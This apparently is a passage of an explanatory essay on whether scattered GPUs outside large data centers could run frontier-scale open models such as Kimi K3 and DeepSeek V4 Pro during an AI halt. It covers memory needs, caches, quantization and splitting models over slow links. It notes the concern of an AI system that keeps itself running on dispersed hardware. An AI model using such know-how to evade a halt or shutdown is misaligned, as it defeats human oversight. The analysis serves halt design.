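# Could scattered GPUs outside the large data centers run frontier-scale AI models during a halt?

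## What does it take to run a large model, and what would a halt leave running?

An AI halt is a coordinated stop to training or running advanced AI models, whether companies agree to it or governments enforce it. Proposals for a halt generally target hardware. Advanced models need accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a handful of very large companies own most of the world's supply. The remaining accelerators, the long tail, belong to smaller cloud firms, people who rent out machines through online marketplaces, businesses, laboratories and hobbyists.

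The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors a halt, defines a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until there is good reason to think that progress can resume safely. One research question the paper leaves open is which computing hardware would need monitoring once the halt had begun. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly simple, technically, to shut down AI systems that run only in data centers, but they are unsure whether a system that has spread across personal computers could be shut down at all.

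Voluntary pauses can be far narrower than MIRI's moratorium. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The delay does not affect existing models. Amodei added that only a law would secure wide compliance. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports critics' fear that such slowdowns would entrench the largest companies just as others are catching up. The concern here is the opposite, that the largest companies would stop while someone smaller carried on with hardware that nobody is watching.

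How much AI computing would continue during a halt depends on which companies comply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a halt by those five alone would leave most of it running. But much of the rest is in the data centers of the same few giant cloud companies. The case worth examining is the stricter one, in which those companies also comply and far less computing power remains.

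This question has two parts. The first is whether a frontier-scale model, one as large as the most capable models of its time, can run on long-tail hardware at all. The second is whether it can run there at a scale that matters, fast enough and for enough users. Showing that a model can run at all is little evidence that it can run at that scale.

### The hardware that would remain

Neoclouds are young, comparatively small cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. They wire together many nodes inside one building, where each node is a server that typically holds eight accelerators joined by very fast links. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers, up from 124 thirteen months earlier. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, according to Epoch AI, compared with 1,900 megawatts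 across all the data centers that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. Any serious halt would cover CoreWeave, but it is less clear whether it would cover the many much smaller providers.

On a marketplace such as Vast, many separate owners list their accelerators for rent. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* therefore lists brokers, platforms and aggregators separately from the neoclouds. A renter usually gets one node or part of one. The links inside a good node are very fast, but separate nodes may be connected only by the ordinary internet. A government could order the platform to close, but the owners would still have their machines and could look for renters elsewhere.

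The RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. Apple's Mac Studio desktop now has at most 96 GB, because Apple withdrew the larger versions during the 2026 memory shortage (Yuan and Long, 2026, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*). Neither can hold a frontier-scale model alone, so their owners would have to form a swarm, in which each machine stores part of the model and passes its results to the others over the internet.

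The term "decentralized compute" often covers three setups whose most important difference is where the slow links are. A neocloud cluster need not have any. Rented marketplace servers have slow links between nodes, so a model that fits on one node can run without using them. In a swarm, the links between all the machines are slow, and every piece of output has to cross them.

### How a model produces text

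Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers set during training, arranged in a stack of 40 layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through the layers in order. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

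The toy model is a mixture of experts, as most of the largest open models now are. Each layer has a shared part of 0.1 billion parameters plus 24 blocks, called "experts", of 0.1 billion each. A small router sends each token to four of the 24 experts. Each token therefore uses 0.5 billion parameters per layer, which adds up to 20 billion *active* parameters out of the model's 100 billion *total* parameters. This greatly reduces arithmetic but not storage, since the next token may need any of the experts that this one skipped. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the design among the trends that make inference (running a trained model) harder, because it increases both memory and communication needs.

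The storage a model needs depends on the number of bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the toy model takes 200 GB. Quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits, reduces that to 100 GB at 8 bits and 50 GB at 4, usually with some loss of quality. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version needs three H100s, while the 4-bit version fits on one and leaves 30 GB free.

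Now a user pastes in a document of 10,000 tokens and asks a question about it. Two phases follow.

In *prefill*, the model processes all 10,000 tokens together. This takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, or $2 \times (20 \times 10^9) \times 10^4 = 4 \times 10^{14}$, which takes an H100 at least 0.4 seconds at its peak of about 990 trillion operations a second. Each parameter fetched from memory is used for many tokens, so reading the parameters takes only 15 milliseconds, and arithmetic limits the speed.

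Prefill also leaves something behind. In every layer the model computes "keys" and "values" for each token, which all later tokens will need, and software stores them in a KV cache so as not to compute them again. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the size as

$$\text{KV cache} = 2 \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{head size} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{layers} \times \text{tokens}$$

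where the heads are the parallel units of a layer that compare tokens with one another. Give the toy model 8 such heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, and each token costs 164 kilobytes. The 10,000-token document then takes 1.6 GB, and a working session of 100,000 tokens 16 GB.

In *decode*, the model generates its answer one token per pass. It ordinarily can't run several passes at once, because each token depends on the one before.

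### Why memory binds before arithmetic

To generate each token of the answer, the H100 has to read the 20 billion active parameters (10 GB at 4 bits) and the user's 1.6 GB cache from memory. Its memory delivers about 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes 3.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units, the expensive part of the chip, are idle roughly 99% of the time.

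The textbook chapter turns this into a lower bound for small groups of users:

$$\text{time per token} \geq \frac{\text{users} \times \text{KV cache per user} + \text{parameter bytes read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

The formula gives a maximum of 285 tokens a second for one user of the toy model, and real software is slower. The standard remedy is batching, which serves several users in the same pass so that the parameters are read only once for all of them. Each user still needs a separate cache, and the 30 GB left on the card has room for 18 users with a 10,000-token document each, or just one with a 100,000-token session. At long contexts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the caches rival or exceed the parameters in size and limit the speed more than the size of the model does.

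Batching works less well for mixtures of experts. With 18 users, each sent to four experts out of 24, nearly every expert in every layer is in use, so the card must read almost its entire 80 GB per pass, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user gets about 41 tokens a second and the card produces some 740 in total, only 2.6 times its output for one user. Batching helps more once every expert is in use, because further users then add only their caches. For DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 256 experts per layer, Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users before its arithmetic became the limit, more than a whole eight-GPU node could hold given the size of their caches. They estimate that such a node uses about 0.6% of its peak arithmetic, and 0.03% with a single user. Their paper argues for a rival kind of chip, so they have a reason to emphasize the waste, but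 others find the same pattern. In *SPAD* (2025), a simulated H100 with half its cores removed took only 22% longer to decode. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, trace the mismatch to the years from 2012 to 2022, when the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold.

Leftover chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from a chip's peak arithmetic. This measure works well for training but poorly for decode, where an older chip with plenty of memory can be more useful than its rating suggests. The model also has to fit in memory before speed matters. Ma and Patterson write that memory capacity determines the minimum hardware.

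### Running a model against training it

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, according to a rule that the chip company MatX takes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020). If the toy model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be $6 \times (20 \times 10^9) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, counting only active parameters. One H100 can run the finished model but would need 38 years to train it, even if it always ran at peak speed. A thousand H100s would need two weeks at that speed.

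Training also takes more memory. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a real model with 13 billion parameters, which takes 26 GB plus caches to run. Training it might take about a hundred times as much: 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for the optimizer (the running statistics that guide each adjustment) and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Engineers can store fewer intermediate results by recomputing them when needed, but training still takes much more memory than running the model. The chips in a training run also have to exchange data because they all work on one job, whereas two copies of a finished model can serve two users without exchanging anything.

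Inference is more sensitive to delay than training, because a user or a program waits for every token, while nobody waits for an individual training step. When a model is split across several chips, the chips exchange many small messages to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that the fixed delay per message limits fast inference more than the volume of data does. These delays are some millionths of a second inside a node and thousands of times longer over the internet, which is the main reason to doubt that swarms of scattered GPUs could run frontier-scale models.

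Stopping training and stopping inference are therefore separate tasks in designing a halt. Barnett and colleagues treat them as separate capacities that a government may need, and point out that once dangerous models exist, the work shifts to stopping inference. A rule based on finding thousands of chips in one place will catch a training run but not the single H100 running the toy model.

### Three levels of scale

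Whether long-tail hardware can run a model depends on how much running is meant. Three levels cover most of what people worry about.

**One working copy** means that someone has loaded the complete model and it answers at a usable speed for one person or a few. That is enough for a criminal who wants advice, or for a single AI system that keeps itself running. Running one depends on having enough memory with fast enough links. The toy model needs one H100.

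**A fleet of about a thousand agents.** An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A thousand of them could amount to a sizable research staff or hacking operation. Each agent needs its own cache, which grows large because agents build up long contexts. A separate H100 has room for only one 100,000-token session beside the parameters, so a thousand toy agents need a thousand cards. The cards in an eight-card node share one set of parameters, which leaves room for about 35 sessions per node, so about 230 cards are enough. Fast links therefore let the same number of chips run about four times as many agents, which favors neoclouds and marketplace servers over lone cards.

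**A service for millions of people.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million), with roughly half used for inference, and around a billion users. That is one inference H100-equivalent for somewhat more than a thousand users, most of whom are idle at any given moment. At the same ratio, ten million users would need fewer than ten thousand. A small operator would probably serve fewer users per chip, because OpenAI can keep very large batches full. In Yuan and Long's comparison, serving DeepSeek-R1 to sixteen people at a comfortable speed on an eight-GPU node costs about $21 per million tokens, while serving thousands of users on a 96-GPU cluster costs 26 cents.

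## How much memory does a frontier-scale model need?

To run even one working copy of a frontier-scale model, an operator has to fit three things into memory: the parameters (also called weights), a KV cache for each session, and some working space for intermediate results and software. For $P$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each,

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{P \times b}{8} + \text{sessions} \times \text{KV cache per session} + \text{working space}$$

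The weights are usually the largest of the three, and serving fewer people does not shrink them. Working space is small, but every setup needs it. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide from the makers of a widely used inference program, recommends settings that leave 5 to 10% of each chip's memory free.

### The largest open models

Models with open weights matter most here, because operators outside the large data centers could download them before a halt began. The largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion. Almost every layer has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them.

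K3's download is about 1.56 TB, according to a user's post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. That is more than the 1.4 TB it would take at exactly 4 bits per parameter, and the published dimensions of the layers account for the difference. Roughly 2.72 trillion parameters are in the experts. Moonshot stores these in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, so each one takes 4.25 bits and together they take 1.45 TB. The other 55 billion or so parameters, which every token uses, take 0.11 TB at 16 bits.

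DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active. Its expert weights are stored at 4 bits each and most of the others at 8. vLLM's guide lists 865 GB for the April 2026 preview and 893 GB for the August release, which includes a small extra module that speeds up decoding. The guide also mentions about 960 GB in one place, which doesn't match its own file sizes. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists a download of 805 GB, which is consistent with vLLM's figure for the preview because 805 binary gigabytes of $2^{30}$ bytes are about 865 decimal gigabytes.

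None of the main open releases of autumn 2026 was larger than K3:

- Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei has announced support for it on its own accelerators.
- MiniMax, another Chinese company, announced M4 in early December with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports that the company plans to publish the weights but had not yet done so. They would take about 1.4 TB at 4 bits.
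- The French company Mistral published a model of about one trillion parameters in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. That is 500 GB at 4 bits.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables, of which each token uses only a small part. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take around 375 GB. DeepSeek (2026) says this model beats V4 Pro, which the company is phasing out, and cites tests by several outside parties. If that holds up, the memory needed for a given level of ability fell by more than half within months, even though the largest models stayed as large as before.

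### Which hardware holds them

The table shows how many machines are needed to hold the weights alone, based on the manufacturers' nominal memory sizes. The last column covers a hypothetical model with 5 TB of weights, larger than any open release so far.

| Hardware | Memory | DeepSeek V4 Pro (865 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) | 5 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 28 cards | 49 cards | 157 cards |
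| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, or the largest Mac Studio now sold | 96 GB | 10 | 17 | 53 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop | 128 GB | 7 | 13 | 40 |
| Mac Studio, withdrawn version | 512 GB | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Node with 8 × H100 | 640 GB | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 8 nodes |
| Node with 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | fits on one | 2 nodes | 5 nodes |
| Node with 8 × B200 | 1,536 GB at most | fits on one | 2 nodes | 4 nodes |
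| Node with 8 × B300 or AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | fits on one | fits on one | 3 nodes |

One good rented server has enough memory to run V4 Pro. vLLM lists single eight-chip nodes of H200, B300 and MI355X among its recommended setups, and Nvidia lists the B200 as supported hardware. H100 nodes made up much of the industry's capacity a few years ago, but a single one has too little memory.

K3 is slightly too large for a server with eight B200s. Even with the full 192 GB per chip, the server has 24 GB less memory than the weights need, before any cache or working space, and Nvidia's own DGX B200 server offers only 1,440 GB. SemiAnalysis also found that K3 does not fit on one eight-chip B200 server. An operator needs either two such servers or one of the newest generation, and fewer of those are in the long tail's price range.

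The desktop that comes closest to having enough memory is the 512 GB Mac Studio, which Apple no longer sells but some people still own. Two of them together could hold V4 Pro's weights.

### The minimum and the recommended setup

A model that fits in memory does not necessarily run well. V4 Pro takes up 865 GB of the 1,128 GB on one H200 node, and vLLM's recommended arrangement uses much of the remaining 263 GB. It divides the experts among the eight chips but keeps a copy of the parts that all tokens use on every chip. From the layer dimensions that SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists, those common parts come to about 25 billion parameters, or 25 GB at 8 bits, so the seven extra copies take up 175 GB. That leaves around 11 GB per chip, or a few gigabytes after the software reserves its safety margin. This is probably why vLLM caps sessions at 800,000 tokens on the H200, although the model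 accepts a million.

The same arrangement would not work for K3 on a B300 node. K3's common parts take 111 GB, so eight copies plus the experts would need 2,335 GB, slightly more than the node has. The chips must instead split each layer's common parts among themselves and exchange partial results as they go.

For K3, the Hugging Face post lists the smallest workable setups from vLLM's documentation: eight B300s, eight MI355Xs or sixteen B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. Using 64 instead of 8 mostly lowers the cost per token and has little effect on whether the model can run.

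Batching a mixture of experts is efficient only when each expert processes many tokens per pass. An average K3 expert processes one token in 56, so giving every expert 64 tokens per pass takes about 3,600 simultaneous sessions. Eight chips do not have enough memory for that many long caches. If the weights are spread over 64 B300s, with 14 experts per layer on each chip, they take only about 24 GB of each chip's 288 GB, and nearly all the remaining memory is available for caches.

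A company selling K3 to the public would therefore follow Moonshot's advice. But someone who only wants a working copy during a halt, and would otherwise have none, can accept the waste. The minimum is therefore the relevant number for the first of the three levels of scale.

### One long agent session

Suppose an agent's context reaches 100,000 tokens in an afternoon of programming, as it adds files, web pages and the output of its own commands. In a conventional model with V4 Pro's 61 layers, 8 KV heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, the cache costs

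$$2 \times 2 \times 128 \times 8 \times 61 \approx 250{,}000 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or 25 GB for that session. A session of a million tokens would take 250 GB, more than the memory of three H100s, for one user.

Newer models need a much smaller cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, puts the cache for a million tokens at 10% of the size of DeepSeek V3.2's, which was already well below the conventional figure. V4 Pro achieves this mainly by merging tokens. About half its layers compress every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and the other half compress every 128. The most recent 128 tokens stay uncompressed because a model usually needs the exact wording of the latest text.

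Each entry holds 512 numbers at about one byte each. Each of the 30 layers that merge 4 tokens into an entry therefore needs 128 bytes per token, plus 16 bytes for an index that finds the relevant entries. Each of the 31 layers that merge 128 tokens needs 4 bytes per token. Together the layers use roughly 4.5 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 GB for a million tokens.

The index also saves time. In the layers with 4-token entries, the model reads only the 1,024 entries most relevant to each new token. It still has to keep all the entries, because others may be relevant to later tokens.

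*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the cache further, to 890 bytes per token. Groups of layers share one set of cache entries instead of each layer storing its own, and the entries use 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained the model with the 4-bit cache from the beginning and reports that it harms quality only marginally.

K3 takes another route. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which stores no list of past tokens at all. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Each such layer keeps a matrix $W$ that maps keys to values. When a token arrives with key $\kappa$ and value $v$, the layer first fades the old contents, at a different rate for each feature of the key, by multiplying $W$ by a diagonal matrix $D$. Then it checks what value the faded matrix would return for $\kappa$, and corrects part of the error:

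$$W_{\text{new}} = W D + \beta\,(v - W D \kappa) \otimes \kappa$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. The matrix is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so the memory these layers need doesn't grow, but old details can fade or overwrite one another. K3's other 24 layers keep an ordinary, growing cache, presumably because some tasks need exact recall.

Moonshot's model card does not say how many numbers each of those 24 caches stores per token. If each stores 576 numbers at 16 bits, as in the company's earlier K2 model, together they take up about 28 kilobytes per token.

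| Design | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 61 layers | 250 KB | 25 GB | 250 GB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (implied by the 10% figure) | about 45 KB | 4.5 GB | 45 GB |
| Kimi K3 (assumed cache width) | about 28 KB | 2.8 GB | 28 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 4.5 KB | 0.45 GB | 4.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | 0.9 GB |

The new designs matter a lot for a halt because a small operator who can load a large model can usually run many long agent sessions on it too. The conventional design would have left room for a handful. With the new designs, the weights account for nearly all of the memory needed.

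While an agent waits for a program to finish or a web page to load, vLLM can also move its cache from the accelerator to the server's ordinary memory and bring it back later. Moving 4.5 GB over a modern server's internal connection takes around a tenth of a second.

### Squeezing the weights below 4 bits

For a long time, hobbyists fit large models onto smaller machines mainly by quantizing them, which cuts the file size fourfold when going from 16 bits per weight to 4. Most of that saving is gone now because developers already quantize the models themselves. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits from the first stage of fine-tuning, and DeepSeek did something similar with V4. Anyone who wants a smaller file has to use fewer bits than the model was trained for.

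An H100 node has 640 GB of memory. To fit in it, V4 Pro would have to average under 3.2 bits per parameter and K3 under 1.8, even with no memory set aside for caches. Fitting V4 Pro on a 96 GB card would require about half a bit per parameter. K3 would take 350 GB even at one bit per parameter.

A model's quality falls slowly at first and then quickly as its parameters are stored in fewer bits. Frantar, Ashkboos, Hoefler and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, compressed a model of 175 billion parameters and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. It rose from 8.34 at 16 bits to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits. These losses were small because the method adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for each rounding error. Simple rounding to 3 bits made the model useless, with a perplexity above 7,000.

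These results probably make extreme compression look better than it would be for current models. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that quantizing a finished model does more harm the more text it was trained on, and V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as the model in *GPTQ*. Perplexity may also understate the harm to agents. One bad step can make an agent fail a task that takes hundreds of steps, so a slight loss per token may matter more to it than to a chatbot.

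Running a smaller model at its intended precision is a better option than extreme quantization of a larger one. An operator with one H100 node could quantize V4 Pro to 3 bits and have 40 GB left for everything else. The same node could hold V4.1-Flash at 4 bits with more than 250 GB to spare, and DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash is a better model than V4 Pro.

### Ordinary memory and disk

The other way to get around the limit is to keep the weights in cheaper memory or on disk. A large server can hold a terabyte or more of ordinary memory (RAM), and a solid-state disk holds several terabytes. Mixture-of-experts models suit this well, because the operator can put the parts used for every token on a graphics card and leave the experts in RAM.

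The 25 GB that V4 Pro uses for every token just fits on one RTX 5090. Each token also uses experts totaling 24 billion parameters, or about 13 GB, which are read from the server's RAM. A good server reads RAM at around 500 GB a second, so this takes 26 milliseconds, and the card needs another 14 milliseconds for its own share. One user could therefore get at most about 25 tokens a second. K3 would need about 1.45 TB of RAM and two 96 GB cards, and by the same calculation would produce at most 9 tokens a second.

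Real systems fall well short of such ceilings. In tests by its developers in early 2025, KTransformers, an open-source program from Tsinghua University built for this purpose, ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits on a two-processor server with one 24 GB gaming card. It produced about 11 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Prefill, the processing of the prompt, was the greater weakness, at roughly 255 tokens a second in the best configuration that used all the experts. At that speed, an agent that starts with a 100,000-token prompt would take six and a half minutes to produce its first word.

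Storing parameters in RAM does not reduce the model's quality, since the parameters are the same wherever they are stored, but it limits how many users a server can handle. Twenty sessions on the V4 Pro setup would together use about 104 different experts per layer, compared with 6 for one session, and the server would have to read all of them from RAM for every pass. Each session would drop to around 2 tokens a second, so a server like this suits one patient user but not many agents running at once.

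Disk is slower again, by a factor of about 35. A fast solid-state drive reads 14 GB a second, so each token would take nearly a second for V4 Pro and almost two for K3. A 500-token answer from V4 Pro would take about eight minutes, and an agent that writes 20,000 tokens per task would need five hours just to write them. That may still be enough for a criminal who wants the answer to one question, but probably not for much else.

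### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and outside estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) used prices and speeds to estimate roughly 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from his company xAI, were built on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Nobody outside xAI has checked his figures, and the models in Epoch AI's estimate are two years old, so neither source establishes the size of the models the leading laboratories run today.

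At K3's ratio of bytes to parameters, 6 trillion parameters would take 3.3 TB. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek, an open-model developer, is training a 2-trillion-parameter model and intends to reach 8 trillion later. The larger model would need about 4.5 TB. So a 5 TB model, with 9 or 10 trillion parameters at roughly 4 bits each, is a reasonable stand-in for a model bigger than today's open ones.

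Such a model would not fit on any eight-chip node in the table. Three B300 nodes could hold it with about 1.9 TB left over. One Nvidia GB300 rack, which connects 72 chips by fast internal links and has over 20 TB of memory, could also hold it. On older hardware, it would take five H200 nodes, or eight H100 nodes with almost no memory to spare. On gaming cards, it would take 157 machines, all of which would have to stay online for the model to run.

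Even 64 H100s are a small order for a neocloud, so the number of chips is not the obstacle. A determined buyer could probably also rent them through a marketplace, eight at a time, but the eight nodes may be in eight different cities. Whether they can run the model at a useful speed depends on how much data they have to exchange for each token, and how often.

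## Which ways of splitting a model work over slow links?

Links differ in bandwidth, which is how much data they carry per second, and in delay, which is how long even the smallest message takes to arrive. Better equipment raises bandwidth, but delay has a physical minimum because light in optical fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond. A message that travels 4,000 km takes at least 20 ms.

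Between two layers, Kimi K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers called its hidden state. At 16 bits per number, it takes up about 14 KB.

| Link | Bandwidth in one direction | One-way delay | Time to transmit 14 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in an H100 node | 450 GB/s | about a microsecond | 0.03 microseconds |
| Between nodes in one building | 50 GB/s per chip | a few microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
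| Between data centers, at 10 Gbit/s | 1.25 GB/s | 1 ms in one city, 20 to 40 ms across a continent | 11 microseconds |
| Between homes | 20 to 500 Mbit/s | 10 to 50 ms | 0.2 to 6 ms |

The bandwidths in the first two rows are nominal hardware speeds, and the 10 Gbit/s for a rented server is an assumption. The bandwidth range for homes comes from *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which presents BloomBee, a system for running models on scattered GPUs. The delays are typical values.

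For a single token, delay matters more than bandwidth on all of these links. The examples below assume a delay of 25 ms per message, which is reasonable for machines scattered across one continent, and a bandwidth of 100 Mbit/s for homes. Delays would be much shorter within one city and longer between continents.

### Splitting the work inside each layer

A layer multiplies the hidden state by several large matrices. Tensor parallelism gives every chip a slice of each matrix, so all the chips work on the same token at once. Each chip then has only a partial result, and the chips have to add their results together, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. A layer usually needs two all-reduces, one after the attention step, which compares the token with earlier ones, and one after the experts.

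K3 has 93 layers, so each token takes about 186 exchanges, one after another:

$$186 \times 25 \text{ ms} \approx 4.7 \text{ seconds per token}$$

A 500-token answer would take 39 minutes. Using fewer machines does not help, because two machines that split every layer between them need the same 186 exchanges as fifty machines do.

That estimate assumes every machine sends its partial result directly to all the others. With K3 on seventeen 96 GB cards in different homes, each card would upload 43 MB per token, which takes another 3.4 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Splitting the addition across the cards would cut each card's upload to about 5 MB, but each exchange would then take two rounds of messages, doubling the total delay.

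These exchanges take up a noticeable share of the time even on the fastest links. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a report from the group behind the inference program SGLang, describes how engineers raised K3's speed for one user from 44 to 113 tokens a second on data-center hardware. Faster communication between chips contributed 28 of the 69 extra tokens a second, more than any other type of improvement. At 113 tokens a second, a pass through all 93 layers takes 9 ms, which is less time than one message takes over the internet.

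Tensor parallelism also wastes memory on K3. The 24 layers that keep a growing cache have only one KV head each, so the cache can't be split by head and every chip stores a full copy. LMSYS splits it by token instead, with each chip storing every eighth token of the context. This makes room for almost eight times as much context but requires another exchange between chips in each of those layers.

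Expert parallelism puts different whole experts on different machines. In each layer, the machine handling a token sends the hidden state to the machines that hold the experts chosen for that token, then collects the results. This again takes two exchanges per layer. One of K3's layers has no routed experts, so the total is 184 exchanges, or 4.6 seconds.

It also moves far more data. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the traffic as 3 bytes per number for each chosen expert, 1 byte on the way out and 2 on the way back. K3 shrinks the hidden state to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the experts, which halves the traffic, but it uses 16 experts per layer. At the same precision, that comes to

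$$3 \times 3{,}584 \times 16 \times 92 \approx 15.8 \text{ MB per token}$$

Seventeen homes that upload at 100 Mbit/s could together carry this traffic for about 13 tokens per second, or perhaps 20 if each machine combined its experts' results before replying. Serving more users at once would not raise that limit. DeepSeek found that inside a data center this traffic takes less time than the computing, so the two can overlap.

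### Splitting the model between layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine computes its layers and sends the hidden state to the second, and so on. The last machine picks the next token and sends it back to the first. The number of messages therefore depends on the number of machines instead of the number of layers. A conventional model with K3's hidden size sends 14 KB per token from each stage to the next, which takes just over a millisecond at 100 Mbit/s.

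Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, checked a simple formula for the time per token against experiments with Petals, a program for running models in swarms:

$$\text{time per token} = \sum_{\text{machines}} (\text{communication time} + \text{layers held} \times \text{computing time per layer})$$

K3's weights take 1,560 GB, so an average layer takes 16.8 GB. A 32 GB gaming card can hold one layer but not two, and a 96 GB card can hold five. That is why the chain needs 93 gaming cards, although 49 have enough memory in total. Three H100 nodes could just hold K3, but four leave more room for caches. At 25 ms per hop, including the hop back to the start, and with computing time left out, the delays are:

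| Machines | Layers on each | Stages | Delay per token | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB gaming cards | 1 | 93 | 2.3 s | 0.4 |
| 96 GB cards | 5 | 19 | 0.48 s | 2.1 |
| Nodes with 8 × H100 | 23 or 24 | 4 | 0.1 s | 10 |

The chain of H100 nodes is more than twenty times as fast as the chain of gaming cards over the same internet links. Inside each node, the eight chips can use tensor parallelism because their 186 exchanges per token run over fast links. Only the four hand-offs between nodes are slow. If the nodes are in one city, with 1 ms between them, the total delay from these hand-offs drops to 4 ms.

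Computing time would not change this ranking. Each token uses about 136 GB of K3's weights, and a current gaming or workstation card reads around 1.8 TB per second. The cards work one after another, so reading the weights takes about 0.08 seconds per token, no matter how many cards share the layers.

The table also assumes that each machine sends its output straight to the next one. In Petals, every hand-off goes through the user's computer, which keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine so that it can replace any machine that drops out. Each stage therefore requires a round trip. On the gaming cards, that adds up to 186 messages and 4.7 seconds per token, as slow as tensor parallelism.

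### Many requests in the same pipeline

Network delay limits how fast each user gets tokens, but it doesn't have to limit total output, because the machines can work on other users' tokens while one user's token is traveling.

Take the nineteen 96 GB cards, and suppose that each needs 5 ms to compute its five layers for one token. A full trip takes 19 × (5 + 25) = 570 ms. With a single user, each card works for 5 ms and then waits for 565. With 114 users whose tokens follow one another at 5 ms intervals, every card is always busy and the chain produces 200 tokens a second. Each user still gets fewer than two. In general, keeping all the cards busy takes

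$$\text{sessions in flight} = \text{stages} \times \frac{\text{computing time per stage} + \text{delay per hop}}{\text{computing time per stage}}$$

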